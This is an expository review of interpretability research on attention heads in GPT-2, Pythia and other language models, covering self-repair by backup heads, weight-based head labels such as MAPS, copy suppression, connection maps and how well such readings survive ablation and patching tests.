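Self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate for removed heads, has been studied most closely in GPT-2 small, using prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The model should answer "Mary", and three heads copy that name to the output. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found in *Copy Suppression* that two other heads normally lower the score of a name the model is about to predict. When the three copying heads are removed, these two heads have less to suppress, which accounted for 39% of the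 self-repair.

A removal test can greatly understate a head's effect when other heads compensate for its loss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in which the intact model scores "Mary" above "John" by 2.57 on average. Removing the three copying heads changes this margin by only 0.28, or 11%, because eight known backup heads compensate. Removing the copying heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

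To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure how much a head's importance grows once the main heads are gone:

growth = (effect of removing the head after the main heads) − (effect of removing it from the intact model)

An irrelevant head has little effect in either state, while a backup's effect increases. Ranking heads by this increase places a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best of the compared methods that use only the intact model. Gong and colleagues also prove that no method based on a head's activity and removal effect in the intact model can always tell a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant head. This limit doesn't apply to a static score, because a head's weights are the same whether or not it is active.

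Their control was stricter than the layer-matched ones. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the copying heads in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the model's output. After these sets were removed, the method ranked a backup first only about 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The backups therefore responded to the loss of the copying heads, not to damage in general.

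Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backups wake up when something breaks. In their account, some components always push against the answer in proportion to the signal they receive from the main component. Removing that component weakens the opposing push, which then looks like help. The contribution E of such a counterweight follows a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is the dose from their scale, "own" is the component's contribution at the midpoint and γ is negative for a counterweight. Let own be 0.5 and γ be −1. In the intact model, where λ = 1, the counterweight contributes −0.5 and opposes the answer. At λ = 0 it contributes +0.5 and supports it, though nothing has switched on.

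They tested this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to judge whether statements were true. Of the 81 neurons and similar directions the main signal could reach, 68 responded reliably to the dose, and 52 of those acted as counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the response at half doses well. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach responded reliably to the dose, all as counterweights. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined.

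These results are good evidence against a sudden switch within the model's normal range of signals. They don't rule one out when zeroing pushes a component far beyond that range, where Ahmad and colleagues found that the response levels off. On either account, the final score of a removal test understates the head's direct contribution, so the dispute matters more for finding the components responsible than for interpreting the score. If those components are already active, small changes to the intact model could reveal them, while a dormant backup might remain hidden until the main heads are removed.

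Self-repair could have affected the MAPS ablation, particularly its null results. Four heads in Llama 3.1 8B pass the 15% threshold for suppressing pronouns. Elhelo and Geva chose which heads to remove based on whether they promote pronouns, so some or all of those four probably stayed in the model. If these heads normally suppress the correct pronoun, removing the heads that promote it could have weakened that suppression and kept the pronoun as the top prediction.

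One could test whether self-repair hid a contribution from Llama's pronoun heads by removing them while fixing every other component's output at its value from the intact run. Gong and colleagues did something similar when they removed the main heads and froze the backup heads at their normal outputs, and the model's preference for the right name fell sharply. If the score of "she" fell much further with the other components fixed than in an ordinary removal, self-repair would have hidden the pronoun heads' contribution. If the score barely changed in either case, those heads would have been contributing little at that position.

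## When does a score show what a head can do rather than what it does?

A static score shows what a head would write if it placed all its attention on the source word. Whether the head does so depends on its QK matrix and the rest of the prompt, and MAPS leaves both out. The score therefore measures what the head can do, even though the head may rarely do it.

Suppose a head processes the prompt "This is a document about Anna". Full attention on "Anna" would give that name a score of 10, and full attention on the other words would give "document" a score of 4. If the head places a fraction *a* of its attention on "Anna" and the rest on the other words, the scores are 10*a* and 4(1 − *a*), so "Anna" ranks first only when *a* is above about 0.29. The head therefore copies "Anna" when *a* = 0.6 and "document" when *a* = 0.2, even though its weights, and so its static score, are the same in both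 cases.

### Head 8.11 in GPT-2 small

Elhelo and Geva report a real case of this kind. Head 8.11 of GPT-2 small (layer 8, head 11, both counted from zero) has a static score of 0.88 for copying names. Its dynamic score is only 0.23 on the prompt "This is a document about" followed by a name, but 0.92 on "John-> John; Donna-> Donna;" followed by a name and another arrow. The GPT-2 list has 132 names, so the head copies about 30 of them on the first prompt and about 121 on the second.

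Part of the gap may come from where Elhelo and Geva measured the head's output. If they used the last token of both prompts, as in their main experiment, they measured it at the name itself in the document prompt, where the model doesn't need to repeat the name. In the other prompt they measured it at the arrow, where the model has to produce the name. The head may therefore copy names mainly where a copy is needed. But the two examples of copying in the arrow prompt may also explain the gap. A prompt such as "John-> he; Donna-> she;" followed by a name and an arrow would show whether the head still copies the name when the examples pair names with pronouns.

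There is independent evidence that GPT-2 small uses head 8.11. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, gave the model 800 invented names such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (", which it should complete with "WVZ". They replaced each head's output with its output on a prompt with a different word, and four heads mattered for all three letters: 8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4. These heads attend to a word's capital letter and copy it. They also replaced every head's output with its average, then restored the important heads one by one. Restoring 8.11 alone raised the third letter's lead over the best wrong letter from about −1 to 2.

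This was hard to see in the weights. García-Carrasco and colleagues made a table like M for the capital letters, and head 8.11's table showed only a faint tendency to map a letter with a space before it, as at the start of a word, to the same letter without the space. The pattern became clear when they added the tables of all four heads. A static score can therefore also understate what a head contributes, because several weak mappings can add up to a strong one. However, the researchers used bare embeddings, and the extra feed-forward step in MAPS might have made the pattern clearer.

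### Other heads decide where a head attends

Elhelo and Geva suggest adapting MAPS to the QK matrix. This would help with heads that always attend to the same kind of word, but where a head attends also depends on what earlier heads have written into the residual stream.

In the acronym task, head 8.11 has to find the first, second or third word. García-Carrasco and colleagues swapped the position vectors of the first and third words, which barely changed where head 8.11 attended. Then, in each earlier head involved, they swapped how much attention the first and third words paid to the marker at the start of the text, an amount that generally falls as a text goes on. This shifted head 8.11's attention, and with both swaps in place, the model's first answer was, on average, the third word's letter. A table of which tokens attend to which would contain none of this positional information.

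Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found a similar dependence in the name task from the previous section, where GPT-2 small has to name Mary as the person to whom John gave a drink. The three heads that copy her name, which they call name movers, attend to "Mary" because four heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal that steers them away from the repeated name. The signal contains both the name "John" and its position. Wang and colleagues replaced the four heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences and found that the lead of "Mary" over "John" was roughly

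lead ≈ 2.31 p + 0.99 t

Here p is 1 if the signal gives the right position and −1 if it gives the position of the other name. Similarly, t is 1 for the right name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name. The actual lead was 3.55 in the intact model and −3.16 with both parts reversed, so the reversal made the model prefer "John". The name movers had the same weights throughout and could copy either name equally well.

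The same can happen without any intervention. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, gave GPT-2 medium a list of three coloured objects and asked for the colour of one of them. The model always answered with one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. The heads that copied the colour were mostly the ones that copied names in the sentences about Mary and John, and the two tasks shared 25 of their 32 most important heads. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four other heads in the middle layers to act as they do in the name task, accuracy rose to 93.7%. Evidently the copying heads could copy colours before the adjustment but often attended to the wrong one.

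### Comparison with heads found by running the model

Elhelo and Geva compared their labels with the heads that these two studies found. Wang and colleagues used path patching, which replaces one head's output with its output on another sentence and lets the change reach the final scores without passing through other heads. In GPT-2 small, three heads, the name movers, strongly supported the right name, and two others, the negative name movers, strongly opposed it. Removing the name movers reduced the right name's lead by only 5% because other heads compensated. Wang and colleagues chose eight of these as the backups.

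| Model | Heads found by running the model | Recovered by MAPS | Additional heads with the same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3 name movers | 3 | 21, including 6 backups |
| GPT-2 small | 2 negative name movers | 2 | – |
| GPT-2 small | 8 backups | 6 | – |
| GPT-2 medium | Movers | All that were counted | 31 |
| GPT-2 medium | Capital heads | All | 15 |

MAPS missed one backup head that copies names and one that suppresses them. For GPT-2 medium, Elhelo and Geva left out five heads that Merullo and colleagues label as movers in a figure, because they found no explanation for the label. They also report 25 additional heads for GPT-2 small in their main text but 21 in their appendix. Suppression heads may account for the difference, but Elhelo and Geva don't say so.

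That MAPS recovers the name movers is only partly independent evidence for it, because Wang and colleagues had already checked those heads' weights with a similar method. They took the residual stream at a name after the first feed-forward block, multiplied it by W_VO, applied the final layer normalization and multiplied by U. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the name was among the top five tokens. All three name movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. With the sign of W_VO reversed, the negative name movers scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

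MAPS does almost the same calculation as the copy score, except that it counts only the top token for copying in GPT-2, starts from the embedding rather than the actual residual stream, and leaves out the final normalization. Heads with copy scores above 95% were therefore very likely to pass its 15% threshold. The independent evidence comes from path patching, which selected heads for their effect on the answer without using their weights. The selected heads also copy names according to their weights, which is good evidence for reading weights in general, but MAPS adds little to it.

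The backups are a better test, since Wang and colleagues identified them by their effect after the removal and described them by their attention and output. MAPS labels six of the eight backups as name copiers. It gives that label to 21 of the 139 heads outside the main five, so eight heads drawn at random from the 139 would include about one. But all eight backups are in the last three layers, and relation heads are more common in the upper half of a model. A fair comparison would need the share of labelled heads among the other heads in those three layers.

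### Unused capacity or false positives?

Not counting the six backups, MAPS labels another 15 heads in GPT-2 small as name copiers. Wang and colleagues had not classified these heads. Elhelo and Geva suggest that the model may use them in other tasks. The labels could also be false positives, either because the weights don't contain the operation or because the model never uses it.

For the name copiers, the weights probably contain the operation. A head that promoted the same name every time would get only 1 of 132 names right, since only its top token counts. The strong correlation between the 15 heads' static and dynamic scores under restricted attention also supports this, as do the copy scores. If the average head's copy score was close to 20%, three name movers among 144 heads could account for only about 2 percentage points, so other heads must have copied names too.

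The 15 additional capital heads in GPT-2 medium are more doubtful, because a head can pass the threshold for that relation by promoting the same ten capitals for every country. Elhelo and Geva don't report a test with forced attention for these heads.

It is harder to tell whether the model uses the additional name copiers. They could have been active and still be missing from the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, because path patching measured the lead of "Mary" over "John", and a head that adds 2 points to both names leaves that lead unchanged. Two of the backups, for example, attended equally to both names and copied both, and Wang and colleagues noticed them only after removing the name movers.

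Head 8.11 is outside the circuit for names but important for acronyms, which supports the idea that a head can have a capacity the model uses elsewhere. But it copies letters in the acronym task, so its label may be too narrow. Elhelo and Geva expect other relation heads to copy names on suitable prompts, but they give figures for different prompts only for head 8.11. To measure how often the model uses the 15 heads, one could run it on ordinary text and record how much each head adds to the score of a name it attends to.

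### Blind spots of token tables

Some heads can matter a great deal even though their tables don't show it. This is most likely in the early layers. The model applies U to the stream after the last layer, so an early head's output only has to be usable by the components that read it before then. In GPT-2 small, heads 2.2 and 4.11, which appear in both the name circuit and the acronym circuit, attend to the previous token and pass on its identity. In the name task, later heads use this information to find where "John" appeared before. The information may look like noise when multiplied by U, because the model uses it to direct attention.

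To read such a head, one could replace U with the QK matrix of a later head:

E W_QK′ W_VOᵀ Eᵀ

Here W_QK′ belongs to the later head and W_VO to the early one. Each entry estimates how strongly the later head attends from one token to a position where the early head has written its output for another token. The result is still a table of tokens, but it describes attention rather than predictions. It also requires guessing which later head reads the early head's output.

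M can't represent positions in any layer, because none of its rows or columns stands for "the name two words back". Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the four heads that steer the name movers with outputs that had the right position but a random name, and the lead of "Mary" fell only from 3.55 to 2.45. These four heads therefore rely mostly on information that a list of token pairs can't express.

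A correct label can also miss a head's role, as it does for some of the heads that supply the position. These are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help predict the token that followed it, but in the name task the model uses their output to locate the repeated name. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of these heads and of others that detect repeated words. Substituting outputs with altered positions did at least 88% as much damage as replacing the output of the four steering heads. Substituting outputs with different names in the same positions did less than 8% as much.

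MAPS also leaves out the biases, constants that a layer adds to its results. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so its value bias b_V adds the same vector, b_V W_O, whatever the head attends to. If this vector favours certain tokens, the head promotes them on every prompt, but the table doesn't show this effect. Promoting them could also move a correct answer out of the top ten.

The learned rescaling in layer normalization can also change the ranking. The toy head from earlier wrote (1.5, 1) for Egypt, which put Paris ahead of Cairo. If the final normalization multiplies the first coordinate by 0.5 and the second by 1, the result is (0.75, 1) and Cairo comes first. Zhang and colleagues note that interpretability studies often leave normalization out for simplicity. This seems to matter little for the name movers, since Wang and colleagues got similar results when they tried to include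 the final normalization in their measurements of what these heads write.

When one head has several operations, its static scores can all be correct and still not show which answer the head will support. Many of the movers in GPT-2 medium also pass the tests for following years, capitals and official languages. If a head's row for "France" has both "Paris" and "French" among its top tokens, the head promotes both whenever it reads the bare embedding of "France". Information about whether the question asks for the capital or the language has to come from what earlier layers added to the residual stream at "France", or from other components.

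A head's role can even vary between prompts of the same type. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, told models that the capital of Poland was London and then asked for the capital of Poland. In Pythia 1.4B, they ran 200 such prompts in batches of five and measured whether each head favoured the false capital from the prompt or the true one from training. Some heads consistently favoured one answer, but the heads' roles varied from batch to batch. Head 15.7 had the most influence in favour of the true capital. When they multiplied its contribution by −0.7, the model gave the false capital on 88% of all 62,992 prompts and the true one on only 4%. They caution that this head may do more than supply memorized capitals.

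## Have other claims read from weights survived causal tests?

Removing a head can show that a model needs it, but not that its label is right. Most of the MAPS ablation has this limit. Other researchers have read operations, connections and directions from weights and then used different interventions, some of which come closer to testing the operation itself.

### A head that suppresses copies

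In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall and colleagues argue that, on all kinds of text, head 10.7 of GPT-2 small mainly keeps the model from naively repeating words. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war".

They read both halves of this description from the weights. For the output, they used the same table as MAPS, except that the first feed-forward block's output replaces the embedding. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, the token itself is among the ten that the head lowers most when attending to it. This corresponds to a MAPS static score of 0.85 for suppressing copies at k = 10, computed over the whole vocabulary. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the".

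MAPS has no counterpart to the other half, which concerns attention. If Ê holds the feed-forward block's output for each token, the table is

N = Uᵀ W_QK Êᵀ

The row for "love" shows how strongly the head attends to each token when the stream at the current position points exactly towards "love" as the next word. In 95.7% of the rows, the token's own entry is the largest. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a head that only matches identical words might produce a similar table. To test this, McDougall and colleagues put Ê on both sides, and the pattern became much weaker.

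The output table also agreed with the running model. When the head placed more than 10% of its attention on a token in ordinary web text, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78% of cases. In many cases where the token was not the most suppressed, the head lowered a closely related word even more, such as "prison" after "prisons". "Suppresses related words" would be a slightly better label than "suppresses copies".

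### Keeping only the claimed operation

McDougall and colleagues tested sufficiency by keeping the part of head 10.7's output that fits the description and deleting the rest. If the description covers everything important about the head, the model's predictions should hardly change. Removing the whole head would instead delete everything it does, whether or not it fits the description.

For each earlier token, let w be the vector that the head adds from it and u the token's unembedding vector. The ablation replaces w with

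w_kept = min(0, w · u / ‖u‖²) u

The ablation keeps only the part of the head's contribution that lowers the prediction of that same token. It also keeps contributions only from the 5% of earlier tokens to which the model assigns the highest probability of coming next at that point in the text. It replaces contributions from all the others with the head's average. In the example, the head can still lower the prediction of "love" because it has attended to "love", but it can no longer directly raise the prediction of "war" or use information from "fair".

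To measure the result, they compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. They then calculated

effect retained = 1 − D_kept / D_removed

D_kept is the average divergence after this ablation, and D_removed is the average when the head's whole direct contribution to the final scores is fixed at its mean. If D_removed were 0.010 and D_kept were 0.0023, the head would have retained 77% of its effect. Head 10.7 retained 76.9% under both restrictions, 81.1% when only its output was restricted, and 95.2% when only the tokens it could read from were restricted. In the 1% of cases where removing the head had the largest effect, it retained 88.1% under both restrictions.

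However, the baseline for this 76.9% is high, because the same ablation also retained more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers. Head 10.7 had the highest figure, which supports its label, but the ablation evidently preserves much of what late heads do even when they are not copy suppressors. Head 10.7's figure should therefore be compared with those of the other heads, not with zero.

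The result also depends on the measure. KL divergence gives little weight to tokens that the model considers unlikely, even when one of them is the correct next token. Measured by the loss, which depends only on the probability of the correct token, the ablation retained 82% of the head's net effect. But the head lowers the loss on some tokens and raises it on others, and these effects partly cancel. When McDougall and colleagues counted the size of every change regardless of direction, the ablation retained only 45% of the effect.

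### A stricter test of the attention

The 95.2% figure is weak evidence for the attention half of the description, because that ablation kept the head's real attention weights and only discarded some of the tokens. A stricter test would calculate the attention from the claimed mechanism alone.

In one such test, McDougall and colleagues calculated the attention to each earlier token using only the part of the current stream that points towards that token, and left the output unchanged. This retained just 25% of the head's effect. The figure rose to 61% after they included related word forms and fitted a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary. The second version has so many fitted numbers that it no longer tests something read directly from the weights.

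Another check shows a similar weakness on the other side of the attention calculation. In the cases where head 10.7 was most useful, McDougall and colleagues replaced its input at the most-attended tokens with the part that the vocabulary table represents. Attention to those tokens, which averaged 0.21 before the change, fell by a median of 0.09. The table therefore captures some of the information that controls where the head attends, but leaves out much of it. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain exactly when the head suppresses copies or how strongly.

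The weight reading gave a useful, though correlational, prediction in another model, GPT-2 medium. Two heads stood out in the attention table, and both were among the three that most opposed the right name in prompts about people such as Mary and John.

A sufficiency test would also suit the successor heads that Gould and colleagues looked for in weights. The ablation could keep only the push towards "Tuesday" when such a head attends to "Monday", and replace the rest of the head's output with an average. If the model still continued lists of days correctly, but failed with the whole head removed, the label would pass tests of both sufficiency and necessity.

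### Heads grouped by their connections

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* doesn't assign operations to heads. Its author, Richard Wang, used the weights to estimate which components can pass signals to one another. Let W be the matrix through which an earlier component writes to the residual stream, and R the matrix through which a later one reads from it. With the matrices in the order in which the signal passes through them, the coupling coefficient is

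C = ‖W R‖ / (‖W‖ ‖R‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If one component writes only along (1, 0) and another reads only along (0.6, 0.8), then C is 0.6, the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Most components use many directions, and the formula becomes

C² = Σ p_k q_l cos² θ_kl

Here p_k is the share of the reader's squared weight in its direction k, q_l is the share of the writer's squared weight in its direction l, and θ_kl is the angle between the two directions. A high value means the later component is most sensitive to the directions in which the earlier one writes most strongly.

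If one of the two sets of directions is rotated at random, C² averages exactly 1/d. For GPT-2 small, with d = 768, this is 0.0013, which corresponds to a C of about 0.036. This baseline keeps the rank and strengths of the real components and randomizes only their orientation, so it is fairer than the random matrices that Elhelo and Geva used for MAPS.

Even so, being far from chance does not single out a connection. When the signal affects which tokens the later head attends to, 89% of GPT-2 small's head pairs are more than two standard deviations from the baseline, some above it and others below. Richard Wang therefore compared each pair with others of the same kind, separated by the same number of layers, and kept 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections. A standard algorithm for finding densely connected groups then divided most of the heads into five communities.

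One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's strongest induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence. Richard Wang had identified those five as induction heads by running the model, not from its weights. The claim read from the weights was that the other 25 heads belong to the same mechanism.

### Removing the community

To test the community, Richard Wang gave GPT-2 small 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The model's average loss was 12.6 nats on the first block and 0.2 on the second, a gain of 12.4 nats from copying. Fixing the outputs of the community's 30 heads at their averages removed 94.7% of this gain. Doing the same to five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9% and a maximum of 4.9%.

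Fixing the five induction heads alone removed 60.8% of the gain, so fixing any group that included them was bound to remove much of it. The other 25 heads in the community are a better test of the map, since they were assigned to it based only on their weights. Fixing those 25 removed 72.9% of the gain, compared with at most 3.5% for matched random sets.

Most of these heads looked unimportant when ablated in smaller groups. Head 4.11, which passes on the identity of the previous token, accounted for 1.9% of the gain by itself, and the other 24 heads for 13.5%, but all 25 together accounted for 72.9%. The most natural explanation is that some of the 24 can take over from head 4.11 when it is missing. The map had placed these heads in one group, but the redundancy showed up only in the ablations.

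The next table gives the results for the other models. The layer-matched controls have as many heads in each layer as the community. The size-matched controls use heads from outside the community, chosen without regard to layer. Values above 100% mean that the second block became harder to predict than the first.

| Model | Heads in community | Whole community | Without its induction heads | Layer-matched control | Size-matched control |
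|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 93.4% | 75.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 108.5% | 102.0% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 32 of 144 | 101.3% | 100.5% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia 160M | 25 of 144 | 86.2% | 92.1% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 97.1% | 96.9% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

The result replicated cleanly in GPT-2 medium. Fixing the model's five strongest induction heads destroyed only 4.7% of the gain, so the heads located by the map mattered far more as a group than those found from their behaviour. In GPT-Neo, removing random heads was nearly as destructive as removing the community, so the result there is not evidence for or against the map. In Pythia 2.8B, the size-matched control rules out the number of heads as the explanation, but the layer-matched control overlaps too much with the community to rule out the layers the heads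 are in.

These tests measure how much one community matters for one task. Richard Wang did not remove the other communities or test a second ability, but the loss on ordinary text provides a partial check. Removing the community from GPT-2 small raised that loss by 0.51 nats, so the damage was not confined to copying. He also notes that the map shows which signals could pass between components, not which ones do when the model runs.

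He also used the couplings to rank GPT-2 small's neurons, the units of its feed-forward blocks, by how strongly they feed into the five induction heads. Fixing the top 100 had almost no effect, but fixing the top 1,000 removed 19.5% of the gain. Fixing any of the matched random sets removed at most 0.9%. This supports using the ranking to find a large, diffuse population of neurons, but not to find a few critical ones.

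### Two directions in the residual stream

Richard Wang then asked which directions in the residual stream matter most for copying. He combined the reading and writing matrices of all the heads with the matrices that link the stream to words and positions, and found the ten directions that these matrices collectively use most. From these ten, he chose the two most closely aligned with position information relative to word information.

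For GPT-2, both steps use only weights. The Pythia results also depend on activations, because Pythia has no weight matrix for positions and he estimated one from the residual stream while the model processed random tokens.

If the columns of V are the two directions, the intervention replaces every stream vector x with

x − x V Vᵀ

before each layer and before the final unembedding. This destroyed between 82% and 96% of the copying gain in six models. In each cell below, the first number is the share of the gain destroyed and the second is the increase in loss on ordinary text, in nats. The third column uses the two directions in which the stream varies most when the model processes ordinary text.

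| Model | Directions chosen with the map | Directions of greatest variation | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% / 1.6 | 87.4% / 7.0 | 0.2% / 0.1 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% / 3.4 | 88.5% / 7.7 | 1.3% / 0.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% / 1.3 | 86.6% / 3.4 | 0.1% / 0.0 |
| Pythia 160M | 95.8% / 8.1 | 42.0% / 3.8 | 3.0% / 0.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 85.9% / 9.7 | 78.0% / 7.2 | 0.2% / 0.0 |
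| Pythia 6.9B | 89.5% / 8.6 | 84.5% / 8.2 | 0.2% / 0.0 |

The random control is too weak a comparison. A random pair of directions carries little of what is in the residual stream, so deleting it barely affects the model. Deleting the directions of greatest variation is a stronger comparison, and in GPT-2 medium and large it removed more of the gain than deleting the map's directions did.

The losses on ordinary text are also a serious problem for the Pythia results. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so an increase of 8.1 nats or more removes at least three quarters of a model's advantage over guessing. A model damaged this badly would probably lose its ability to copy, regardless of what the two directions did before. The evidence for a specific effect on copying is strongest in GPT-2 small, where the map's directions did the most damage to copying and far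 less to ordinary text than the directions of greatest variation did.

Richard Wang left GPT-Neo out of this experiment because deleting random directions destroyed 60% to 98% of its gain. The choice of directions mattered in Pythia 160M. When he ignored position and chose the two directions that the components use most, deleting them reduced copying by only 46%.

### Directions within a head

A head may perform several operations, so a label for the whole head can be too coarse. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, divided the heads of GPT-2 small into separate directions using the singular value decomposition. Let x̄ be the attention-weighted mixture of the vectors that a head reads. Its output is then

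y = Σ σ_k a_k v_k, with a_k = x̄ · u_k

The weights fix the vectors u_k and v_k and the strengths σ_k. Multiplying v_k by U gives a list of token scores that one can read without running the model. The text affects only a_k, which determines how much of that list the head adds, or subtracts if a_k is negative. The decomposition includes the biases, which MAPS leaves out.

The study used prompts such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't", which the model should continue with "he". The strongest direction in head 10.9 promotes "her", "she" and "herself". Its average a_k was −0.27 when the right answer was "he" and 0.65 when it was "she", so the head used the direction as expected from its token list.

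The strongest direction in head 11.7 also favours "herself", "her" and "she". This reading of the weights is correct, but the direction does almost nothing to help the model choose between the pronouns. Its σ_k is 22.1, compared with 9.2 for the direction in head 10.9, so anyone reading only the weights would probably consider it the more important of the two. However, its average a_k was 0.76 for "he" prompts and 0.77 for "she" prompts, so its contribution to the stream differs by only about 0.4 (22.1 × 0.019), compared with 8.5 for head 10.9.

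To find the directions a task uses, Ahmad and colleagues trained a mask value between 0 and 1 for each direction. A value of 1 keeps the direction's normal input, and a value of 0 replaces it with the input from an altered prompt that has a different answer. They rewarded masks that kept few directions while preserving the model's predictions. The direction in head 11.7 received a mask value of about 0.00001. The masks suppressed 97% of the directions for the pronoun task, and accuracy fell only from 77% to 75%.

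This shows that a small set of directions is nearly sufficient for the task, but training on the task selected the set. It doesn't test whether the names Ahmad and colleagues gave to individual directions are accurate, such as "entity salience" for one that influences the attention of head 9.6. They caution that their masks don't fully separate causes of the model's behaviour from correlates.

### Swapping "he" and "she"

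A further experiment did intervene on directions whose weights favour gendered pronouns. On a "he" prompt, Ahmad and colleagues replaced a_k for each of these directions with its average a_k′ from "she" prompts, and did the opposite on "she" prompts. They added the resulting change to the stream after the last layer:

Δ = s Σ (a_k′ − a_k) σ_k v_k

With s = 1, this is a plain swap, and larger values of s amplify it. The next table gives the average lead of the correct pronoun's score over the other pronoun's, and the share of correct predictions that switched to the opposite pronoun.

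| Prompt | Lead before | Lead after plain swap | Switched, s = 1 | Switched, s = 2 | Switched, s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "he" | 2.53 | −1.10 | 83.5% | 100% | 100% |
| "she" | 2.84 | 1.01 | 4.7% | 67.0% | 100% |

If these directions carried all the information about gender, the swap would turn a lead of 2.53 for "he" into a lead of about 2.84 for "she". The plain swap produced 68% of the full change on "he" prompts but only 34% on "she" prompts. The model must therefore have other sources of information about gender, particularly when the answer is "she".

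The amplified results are much weaker evidence. Ahmad and colleagues write that their interventions flip the pronoun with perfect accuracy, but this required doubling the change for "he" and multiplying it by five for "she". They tried multipliers (s) as high as 20. On the dose scale from *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, where 1 is a component's normal signal and −1 is the opposite one, the dose is 1 − 2s. A plain swap (s = 1) has a dose of −1, and s = 20 gives −39, far outside the range the model would normally produce.

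Such a large change was almost certain to succeed. Adding a multiple of v_k to the last stream vector changes the token scores by that multiple of v_k U, apart from the effect of the final normalization, and v_k U is the list that Ahmad and colleagues had already read. With enough amplification, a direction that favours "she" must make "she" outscore the alternatives, even if the model never uses that direction to choose a pronoun.

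Swapping the strongest direction in head 11.7 would normally change the stream by only 0.4, but with s = 20 the change would be about 8.4, nearly the same as a plain swap of the strongest direction in head 10.9. The amplified test could therefore make an unused direction look like one the model relies on. The plain swap is the useful result here because it measures the effect of the model's own signals at their normal size.

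Even a plain swap within a single head may affect only a fragment of an operation, because the parts that Bushnaq and colleagues found in attention layers typically spanned several heads.

The table below compares the interventions by the kind of evidence they provide.

| Claim read from weights | Intervention | Result | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 10.7 lowers words that the model is about to repeat | Keep only this part of its output | 76.9% of its effect retained; many other heads retain over 50% | Sufficiency of the named operation |
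| Head 10.7 attends to a word because the model is about to predict it | Calculate its attention from this signal alone | 25% retained, or 61% with fitted adjustments | Sufficiency of the attention mechanism |
| 25 heads in GPT-2 small connect to its induction heads | Fix all 25 at their average outputs | 72.9% of copying lost; at most 3.5% with matched controls | Importance of the group for one task |
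| 1,000 neurons in GPT-2 small feed its induction heads | Fix them at their average outputs | 19.5% of copying lost; at most 0.9% with matched controls | Importance of the group for one task |
| Two directions link many heads and carry position (partly from activations in Pythia) | Delete them throughout the model | 82–96% of copying lost, with heavy damage to ordinary text in Pythia | Importance, with weak evidence of specificity |
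| Some directions favour "he" or "she" | Swap their values between prompts without amplification | 83.5% of "he" and 4.7% of "she" answers switched | Direct effect of the named signal on the answer |

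## What must be shown before a head's label can be trusted?

Interpretability researchers have not agreed on what evidence a head's label needs. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* is a useful starting point because it ranks claims about a head on five levels. The paper only names the levels, so the table below shows what each could mean for a country-to-capital head.

| Level of claim | Meaning for a country-to-capital head | Evidence required |
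|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Heads with higher scores also rank higher on some other measure | Both measurements for many heads |
| Decodability | The head's output contains the capital | A readout that finds the capital for new countries |
| Intervention effect | Changing the head changes the model's answers about capitals | More damage than from matched control heads, on new countries |
| Specific causal contribution | The head matters more for capitals than for other tasks | The same intervention on control tasks |
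| Mechanistic role | The head supplies the capital by transforming the country it attends to | Interventions on that operation, not just on the whole head |

Huang placed the five copying heads in GPT-2 small on the third level because removing them did more harm than removing matched controls, but the harm was not reliably specific to copying. To place them on the fifth level, Huang would want evidence such as activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its output from another run.

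The agreement between static and dynamic scores in MAPS is evidence of correlation. The dynamic score is also a strict test of decodability. Researchers usually test decodability by training a probe, a small classifier that extracts information from a vector, but a probe can find information that the model never uses. The dynamic score uses the model's own unembedding matrix, so a hit means that the capital is at least in a form that this matrix can decode.

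### Strong evidence that still falls short

A head can pass several tests and fail the next one. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) studied heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on simple problems about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. Five heads in Qwen2.5-7B seemed to handle calculations with clock times. Removing them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats on these problems and by at most 0.486 nats on other kinds. Information about the task could be read from the heads' outputs. Restoring the leading head's normal output over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage.

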